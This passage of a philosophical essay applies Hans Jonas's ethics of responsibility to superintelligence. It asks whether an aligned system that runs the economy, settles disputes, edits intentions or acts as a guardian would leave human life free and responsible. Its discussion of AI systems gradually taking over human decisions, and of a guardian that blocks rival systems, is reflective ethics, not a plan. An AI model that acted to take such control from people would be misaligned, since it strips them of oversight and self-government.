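The protection argument has a better claim to the exception, but the evidence for it would be harder to gather. Its proponents would need to show that the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI is so high that another year of waiting would add more risk than a year of safety research would remove. They would also need reason to think that lesser measures had failed and that a superintelligence would keep the risk down permanently. No such evidence exists today. The argument would become much stronger if cheap methods of making extremely deadly viruses began to spread, provided that a superintelligence could counter them in ways that people with ordinary tools could not.

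No evidence could make the delay argument qualify for the exception. Research on ageing might prove that launching superintelligence would give billions of people much longer lives, but Jonas did not allow longer lives to justify a risk of extinction. Someone who thinks people have duties only to those already alive can accept Bostrom's argument, but they have rejected Jonas's imperative, so they do not need an exception to it.

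## Would a superintelligence that worked as intended leave human life genuine?

Suppose a superintelligence carries out human values as well as its makers hoped, nobody dies, and no tyrant seizes control of it. Jonas's fear of extinction would no longer apply. But his imperative protects genuine human life as well as survival, and he thought life was genuine only where people remained free and able to take responsibility. What would such a system leave them to be responsible for? Any answer has to extrapolate from what Jonas wrote about parents, rulers, machines and medicine.

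### The parent and the statesman

Jonas held that power makes a person responsible for whatever depends on her and will suffer if she fails it. This responsibility runs one way, from the person with power to the one without it. In the fourth chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he chose the parent and the statesman as the "eminent paradigms" of responsibility. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his description of care for dependent children as "the archetype of all responsible action".

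Parents become responsible by having a child and cannot resign, whereas a statesman seeks power in order to take on responsibility. Jonas thought the two were otherwise alike. Both must care continuously for the whole life of those who depend on them, and for a future they cannot control.

A parent's task ends when the child can take responsibility for herself. Parents who still ran their daughter's life when she was thirty, because they made better decisions than she did, would have failed her even if every decision was good. A nation never grows up in this way, so Jonas thought a statesman must, among his other duties to his people, make sure that statesmanship remains possible after him. A ruler who solved every problem of his time but left nobody able or allowed to govern would have betrayed his people.

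An aligned superintelligence that ran the economy and settled disputes would have a parent's power over people, but it could not raise them to be its equals, as parents do with children, unless it redesigned them, which Jonas opposed. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolated volition would hand decisions back as people matured, but the gap in ability would remain. Jonas also pointed out that a ruler is not the father of his people, since he comes from among them and shares their fate. A machine does neither, so it would not fit the role of statesman either.

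The people who launched the system would fit the statesman's role better, and they might be the last to hold it. That possibility is the most serious objection to a successful launch that Jonas's models support, because it applies even if the machine does nothing wrong.

If a superintelligence governed well and nobody could take the power back, its designers could answer for the launch and its users for their requests, but nobody could answer for the thousands of decisions in between. This differs from the ways people already hand over power. Passengers trust a pilot and parliaments let central banks set interest rates, but the pilot answers for a crash and a parliament can change the bank's mandate. Ngono argues that the success of AI increases human responsibility. On Jonas's own principle, this holds only while people keep the power to intervene, because responsibility depends on power.

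### Can a machine have ends of its own?

Perhaps the machine itself would then be responsible. Jonas gave a reason to doubt this in "Cybernetics and Purpose", an essay from the early 1950s that he included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). There he classed machines that pursue goals with the clock, though he did not take up such machines in his later discussion of clocks and courts.

Jonas was answering Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who in a 1943 paper called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. One of their examples was a torpedo with sensors that detect a ship. A regulator compares the torpedo's course with the ship's position, and the rudder corrects the difference until the torpedo hits the ship. Wiener later named the study of such feedback "cybernetics". Its supporters hoped that the same kind of loop would explain how a cat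 stalks a bird and, eventually, how people think.

*Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs 2022) reconstructs Jonas's reply. When a human pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose is hers and the torpedo is her instrument. A regulator could replace her and move the rudder just as she did, but Jonas saw no reason to think that her purpose would then pass into the regulator, which is one more mechanical part, or into the torpedo as a whole. The purpose would still belong to whoever wants the ship sunk.

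According to Jonas, the torpedo lacks need. A cat hunts because it will starve if it does not. Someone can switch a machine off for a year and find the same machine afterwards, but an organism that stops its activity is dead. An organism's actions therefore have a point for the organism itself, because its life depends on them. Jonas concluded that a machine serves ends but has none of its own, because it has no life to sustain. On this view, a superintelligence that prevented wars and cured diseases would be in the same position as the torpedo. Its success would matter greatly to people, but it could not take responsibility, because nothing would matter to it.

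The American philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to arguments of this type in his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He imagined someone who sleeps in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century. To protect the capsule, she builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make its own decisions, since she cannot foresee what it will meet. All the robot's purposes come from hers. But Dennett argued that human beings are also survival machines, which natural selection built to preserve genes. If the robot's purposes are not real because they came from her, then ours are not real either.

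Jonas could answer that genes want nothing, so an organism has no one to borrow its purposes from. He could add that his argument never depended on where those purposes came from, because he was asking whether the thing itself has something to lose. But Dennett's robot makes even that harder to settle, because it will stop for good if it fails to find energy, and that looks much like need.

Sachs thinks Jonas was right about torpedoes but wrong to think that science could never explain purpose. He relies on the organisational approach, which comes from biology and philosophy. Each part of a living cell depends on conditions that other parts produce. For example, the membrane holds in the chemicals from which the cell makes enzymes, and those enzymes repair the membrane. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, but it does nothing to obtain more wax. A cell acts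 to secure the conditions it depends on, and proponents of the approach say that this is what gives it a purpose. Jonas had claimed that only a living observer, who knows need from the inside, could recognise purpose in other living things. If the organisational approach is correct, an observer can identify purpose from how a system is organised.

Sachs still says that machines have only the purposes their users give them. But his criterion concerns organisation and doesn't require flesh. Present-day AI systems depend on people for their electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence that ran the power stations that supplied it, the factories that made its chips and the robots that mended both would be much more like the cell than the torpedo. Sachs doesn't discuss this case, but it suggests that Jonas's denial is weakest for the sort of system that people might put in charge of everything.

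Even if the denial failed, the consequences for human life would be limited. A bacterium has ends but isn't responsible for anything, because responsibility also requires the ability to choose among one's ends and answer for the choice. If a superintelligence could do that too, somebody would be responsible for the world, but people would still have handed their own share of that responsibility to someone better at it. They would also face a powerful being whose interests might conflict with theirs.

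### Bypassing the person

A superintelligence could leave people formally in charge and still wear away their ability to deal with their own lives. In 1972, Jonas described how this might happen when he discussed controlling behaviour with drugs and electrodes. He asked about drugging schoolchildren to make them learn, and whether doctors should pacify aggressive people electronically or produce happiness by stimulating the brain, "independent, that is, of the objects of happiness". A person given such happiness would feel what a parent feels when a child recovers, even though no child had recovered.

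Jonas's objection to the school drug also applies to these cases. He thought that each time we short-circuit a human problem, we take away part of someone's "dignity of personal selfhood" and move society from "responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems".

Taken literally, this would rule out too much. Many people with severe depression find that a drug lets them work, quarrel and make up again, and it would be wrong to say that they had lost their selfhood. Jonas did not say so, since he accepted the relief of distressing symptoms as an ordinary aim of medicine. A better clue to where he drew the line is his passing mention of "preempting care versus enabling care". His teacher Heidegger had made a similar distinction in *Being and Time*, between taking over someone's problem, which can leave him dependent, and helping him take it up himself. A drug is enabling care if it restores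 the depressed patient's ability to face her life.

If two sisters are about to fall out over their late mother's house, an AI assistant could explain to one what the other is hurt about and suggest that they talk. It could instead negotiate with the other sister's assistant and present a settlement that both will like. Or it could notice the first signs of resentment and quietly arrange things so that the quarrel never starts. The sisters might well be happiest with this last option, and a system that learned from their satisfaction would drift towards it, but it leaves them the least to work out between themselves. Jonas's worry about behaviour control therefore extends to systems that use none of the drugs or implants he had in mind.

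In their 2012 paper *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine*, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined an extreme case, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something gravely wrong. A man who intends to murder someone changes his mind and never learns why. Savulescu and Persson granted that this removes some freedom, but argued that freedom is only one value and that the lives saved could outweigh the loss.

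In *Unfit for the Future*, published the same year, Persson and Savulescu started almost where Jonas did. They argued that people evolved their moral feelings in small groups, and that technology now lets them do "ultimate harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They recommended research into biomedical ways of making people more altruistic and just. Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, drew on Jonas to argue that Persson and Savulescu oversimplify the ecological crisis and underestimate what is at stake in moral enhancement.

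Jonas thought that beings who could no longer go wrong would have lost their freedom. One can infer that he might have considered people whose intentions are filtered by a machine well behaved but not good. A defender of the God Machine can reply that most people never form a murderous intention, so the machine would never touch them. Jonas's argument is weak against a device that prevented only murders, much as locked doors and police officers do. The argument gets stronger as the device covers more of a person's conduct. It is stronger still because the device changes her mind, whereas a police officer only stops her from acting on her intention.

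### Death and birth

Most people want to stay alive, so an aligned superintelligence would presumably help them to. Jonas argued that longer lives must mean fewer births. In a population of constant size, the number of births each year equals the population divided by the average lifespan, so doubling the lifespan halves the births.

| Average lifespan in years | Births a year among 8 billion people | Share of people under 18 |
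|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 million | 22.5 per cent |
| 150, which Amodei expects | 53 million | 12 per cent |
| 1,400, which Bostrom assumes | 5.7 million | 1.3 per cent |

In the last case, couples would still have about two children on average, but they would spend only about twenty of their 1,400 years raising them, and one person in 78 would be a child. Jonas asked how right it would be "to preempt the place of youth". He doubted that any amount of experience could replace young people's fresh view of the world. He also suggested that each person may need a limit on their lifespan "to number our days and make them count".

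In a late essay, *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), he also argued that a mind can hold only so many memories. Someone who lived forever would have to lose her past, and with it her identity, or live so much in the past that she had no real present.

The argument about memory assumes a fixed human brain, and a superintelligence might enlarge it, although Jonas would have objected to that too. The argument about numbering our days fits poorly with ordinary experience, because people who live to eighty do not usually waste more time than people did when few reached sixty. The argument about birth is the strongest, because its arithmetic holds for any population that stops growing. Spreading into space, which advocates of longer life can propose so that humanity goes on having children, would only postpone the problem, because a population that doubled every century would grow a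 thousandfold in a thousand years.

None of this makes an aligned superintelligence incompatible with genuine life. People could use it to cure diseases and still accept a limit to their lifespan. But they would have to refuse what they want most, even though the superintelligence could provide it.

### Who may design the children?

Jonas considered the genetic design of future people the most ambitious dream of modern technology. He asked who the "image-makers" would be, and whether anyone has a moral right to experiment on people who do not yet exist. In an essay on biological engineering, he warned that the power living designers hold over their descendants would leave those descendants in servitude to the dead.

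A superintelligence might know enough to avoid the medical accidents, which would answer the part of this objection that concerns experiments, but the rest does not depend on accidents. Lopes (2018), in *A crítica de Hans Jonas ao enhancement humano*, explains the rest through Jonas's view of cloning. A clone's parents and friends already know a great deal about what he may become, because they have seen the person he copies. His life is therefore less open to him than other people's lives are to them, which Jonas described as damage to the clone's selfhood. Lopes argues that genetic design does similar, permanent harm to freedom.

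This reasoning also applies to prediction, though neither Jonas nor Lopes extended it that far. A superintelligence might predict from a child's genes and early behaviour which subjects she will fail, whom she is likely to marry and when she will become ill. If her parents and teachers could consult those predictions, she would grow up as Jonas feared a clone would, even though nobody had cloned or designed her. An accurate machine would do more damage than a mediocre one. Society could avoid this harm by forbidding such forecasts, but the prohibition would have to come from people who understood why they should not want them.

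Hauskeller and Coyne (2019) ask whether people could still live a genuine human life after the radical enhancement that transhumanists recommend. They define genuine humanity with two of Jonas's concepts, the human condition and the idea of Man. They conclude that enhancement could compromise both, and that people should avoid this. Their argument applies directly to a superintelligence that people use to remake themselves, and indirectly to one that leaves bodies and minds alone, because such a machine could still greatly change the human condition by changing what people have to do.

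### Purpose when nobody needs you

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that superintelligence has gone well and asks what people would live for. He distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In the shallower one, machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with other things, which is roughly the situation Jonas had in mind when he attacked Bloch's society of hobbies. In the deeper one, those other things become pointless as well. People don't need to exercise if a pill has the same effect, or to choose curtains if a system can predict what they would choose. A machine might also raise their children better than they could.

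Bostrom offers several defences. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, for instance of beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes by setting themselves goals that include their own effort. If a woman wants to climb a mountain on her own feet, a robot cannot do it for her. Other people might also need something from her that only she can give. A friend wants her to remember his birthday herself, and a community may want its own members to keep up a ritual.

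Jonas would have given no weight to pleasure or beautiful experience, because people can be content without freedom or responsibility. Mountain climbing is a better answer, since the climber can fail. But she chose the climb herself and can abandon it halfway without harming anyone, so it doesn't make the kind of demand that Jonas thought freedom needs.

Needs that only a particular person can meet are different, because the demand comes from somebody else. A dying man may want his daughter beside him, even though a machine would notice his pain sooner and never tire. If she stays away, she has failed him, and no system can make up for that. Such needs give Bostrom's utopia something Jonas could recognise as responsibility, and this is a better reply to him than anything in Bloch.

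The reply holds only while people go on wanting one another. If artificial companions become patient, amusing and always available, the father may come to prefer one, and the daughter's duty would then end without either of them deciding to end it. Bostrom also supposes that people in his solved world could reshape their own minds, so they could remove a longing as easily as satisfy it. Genuine ties would survive if people deliberately protected them. The system could help, but only if people still thought the ties worth the trouble.

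### Is this just attachment to the familiar?

The most pointed criticism of all these worries is that Jonas mistook the way things are for the way they ought to be. People tend to prefer what they already have. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar by chance and could then swap it for the other. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had.

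*The Reversal Test*, a 2006 paper by Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect such bias. If someone says that increasing a quantity would be bad, we can ask whether decreasing it would be good. If she says that this would be bad too, she has to explain why the present amount is about the best. If she cannot, we have reason to suspect that she favours it only because it is the present amount.

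We can apply the test to lifespan. Jonas worried about much longer lives, but he surely would not have wanted people to live only to forty for the sake of a younger and more surprising world. The burden is therefore on him to explain why roughly the present lifespan is best. If people had always lived for 1,400 years, with a few children among them, and a disease threatened to cut their lives to eighty, hardly anyone would welcome it because it would bring more births. Part of that reluctance is the same attachment to the familiar, and taking years from people who have them is worse than not granting them. Still, the example shows that much of the intuition against long life may be habit.

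In *Hans Jonas und die Überwindung des Menschen*, Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo (2017) make the opposite complaint, accusing transhumanists of treating human vulnerability only as something to defeat. For Jonas, vulnerability belongs to life as such, because an organism exists only by continually renewing itself. That is a reason to think a life without any vulnerability would be a different kind of existence. But it does not show how much vulnerability is right, and eradicating smallpox did not make people less human.

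Jonas can answer the test much better when it concerns responsibility. If he says that people would lose too much if machines took over their responsibilities, he can be asked whether people should have more responsibility, by giving up plumbing and hospitals so that everyone had to find water and nurse the sick. He would say no, because his imperative sets a minimum of responsibility, not an ideal amount, and makes no demands above that minimum. Similarly, a doctor who says that a patient needs a certain amount of oxygen can object to removing it and see no benefit in doubling it without being biased towards the present. Bostrom and Ord's test catches claims that the present is the best point on a scale, whereas Jonas's strictest claim is about a minimum.

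This defence requires Jonas to say where the minimum lies. If "genuine" only means "roughly as we live now", he fails the test after all.

### Is "genuine" too vague?

According to Lopes, the Italian philosopher Paolo Becchi objected that Jonas never says what a genuine human life consists in, and concluded that Jonas offers an ethics of life but not of the good life. Lopes answers that Becchi has confused a genuine life with a fulfilled one. A person can live a genuine human life badly, unhappily or wickedly. A life is genuine if it fits the idea of man, and Lopes finds the content of that idea in Jonas's philosophy of biology.

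There Jonas considered three things that only human beings make. Tools show that people can plan. Pictures show that they can separate how a thing looks from the thing itself, and freely alter its appearance in imagination. An animal can perceive a bison, but a person can also draw one that isn't there. Graves show that people think about their own lives and deaths. Jonas thought all the other human abilities, including reason, grew out of the freedom of imagination found in pictures.

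*Hans Jonas' Image Theory* (Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo, 2024) extends this idea to ethics. Someone who can picture a bison can also picture herself, and compare how she acts with how a human being should act. "Willingly or not he lives the idea of man," Jonas wrote, meaning that people measure themselves by it even when they defy it. *Hans Jonas e il tramonto dell'uomo* (Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo) adds that Jonas knew this image changes through history, and that an exceptional person occasionally replaces the prevailing one. So the image of man cannot be fixed, but the freedom to keep revising it has to last.

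This is definite enough to exclude a superintelligence that kept people content by stimulating their brains, edited their intentions, or bred them to a specification. It would also exclude one that fixed a single ideal of humanity and steered every generation towards it, however admirable the ideal. A vague word can still be useful when some cases clearly fit it and others clearly don't, as "cruel" is in law.

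The difficult cases in between depend on whether Jonas requires only the capacity for responsibility or also occasions to use it. Imagine people whose minds are as free as ours, but whose machines handle everything important. If the capacity is enough, their life is genuine. Jonas called human beings "candidates for a moral order", whether or not they act well, which supports the lenient reading, but his claim that there is no freedom outside necessity supports the stricter one.

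In the long run the two readings may lead to the same conclusion, because people learn responsibility by having some. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found growths that can turn into cancer fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and spotting growths is a narrower skill than judgement. But if doctors can lose some of an ability within months of starting to use AI, children who never had to decide anything serious might not develop the capacity that even the lenient reading requires.

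### A superintelligence that holds back

Some advocates of alignment would agree with much of this and propose a machine that prevents extinction, stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, and otherwise leaves people to govern, quarrel and fail by themselves.

Jonas's account of the ancient world unexpectedly supports this proposal. The Greeks in the chorus of *Antigone* were responsible only for their city, and Jonas never doubted that their lives were genuine. So he could not consistently say that a genuine life requires being in charge of the planet's fate. Like the deathless Earth of Sophocles' chorus, a guardian superintelligence would again give people an enclave in which their deeds were small enough to be safe.

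The comparison fails in several ways. A guardian would watch people and make predictions about them, a group of engineers would have installed it, and its protection would depend on software that might change. None of this was true of the Earth the Greeks knew. People under a guardian would also know that they had built it because they could not trust themselves, which is a different image of man from the one in the ode.

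A deeper problem is how much harm the guardian should allow. Greek cities burned, and their people starved and died of plague. A machine that could prevent a famine but stood by so that people could keep their responsibilities would look monstrous. But if it intervened, it would have equally good reason to intervene in the next flood, the next epidemic and the next time a child fell into a river. After enough rescues, there would be little left that people were needed to do.

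Jonas had faced a question with the same structure in theology. In his 1984 lecture *The Concept of God after Auschwitz*, he argued that nobody can believe at once that God is wholly good, all-powerful and at all understandable to people. A God who could have stopped the murders and chose not to would not be good in any sense that people can grasp. Jonas, whose mother died at Auschwitz, gave up the belief that God is all-powerful. He imagined that God left the world to its own course when it began and could not intervene afterwards.

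Jonas could not accept a God who had the power to save people but held back for the sake of their freedom, so he concluded that God really lacks that power. He did not apply this argument to machines, but a superintelligence that could save people and held back for the same reason would be in the same position. By analogy, the system that best protects human responsibility would be one that could not act on its own, rather than one that had decided not to.

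An intermediate arrangement is a system that acts only when elected governments ask it to. People would then keep the decision to ask and the blame for not asking, which is more responsibility than any other version of superintelligence leaves them. But the requests could become a formality. If the machine's advice were nearly always right, a minister who overruled it would usually do harm and would know it. After a generation, ministers might approve its advice as routinely as constitutional monarchs sign laws.

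That would be least likely to happen with questions that superior intelligence does not answer alone. A machine can predict how many lives a dam will save and how many villages it will flood, but whether to build it also depends on what the people who live there owe to one another and to later generations. If they settle that themselves, live with the result and can change their minds, they have something to be responsible for, and children growing up among them can see adults take that responsibility.
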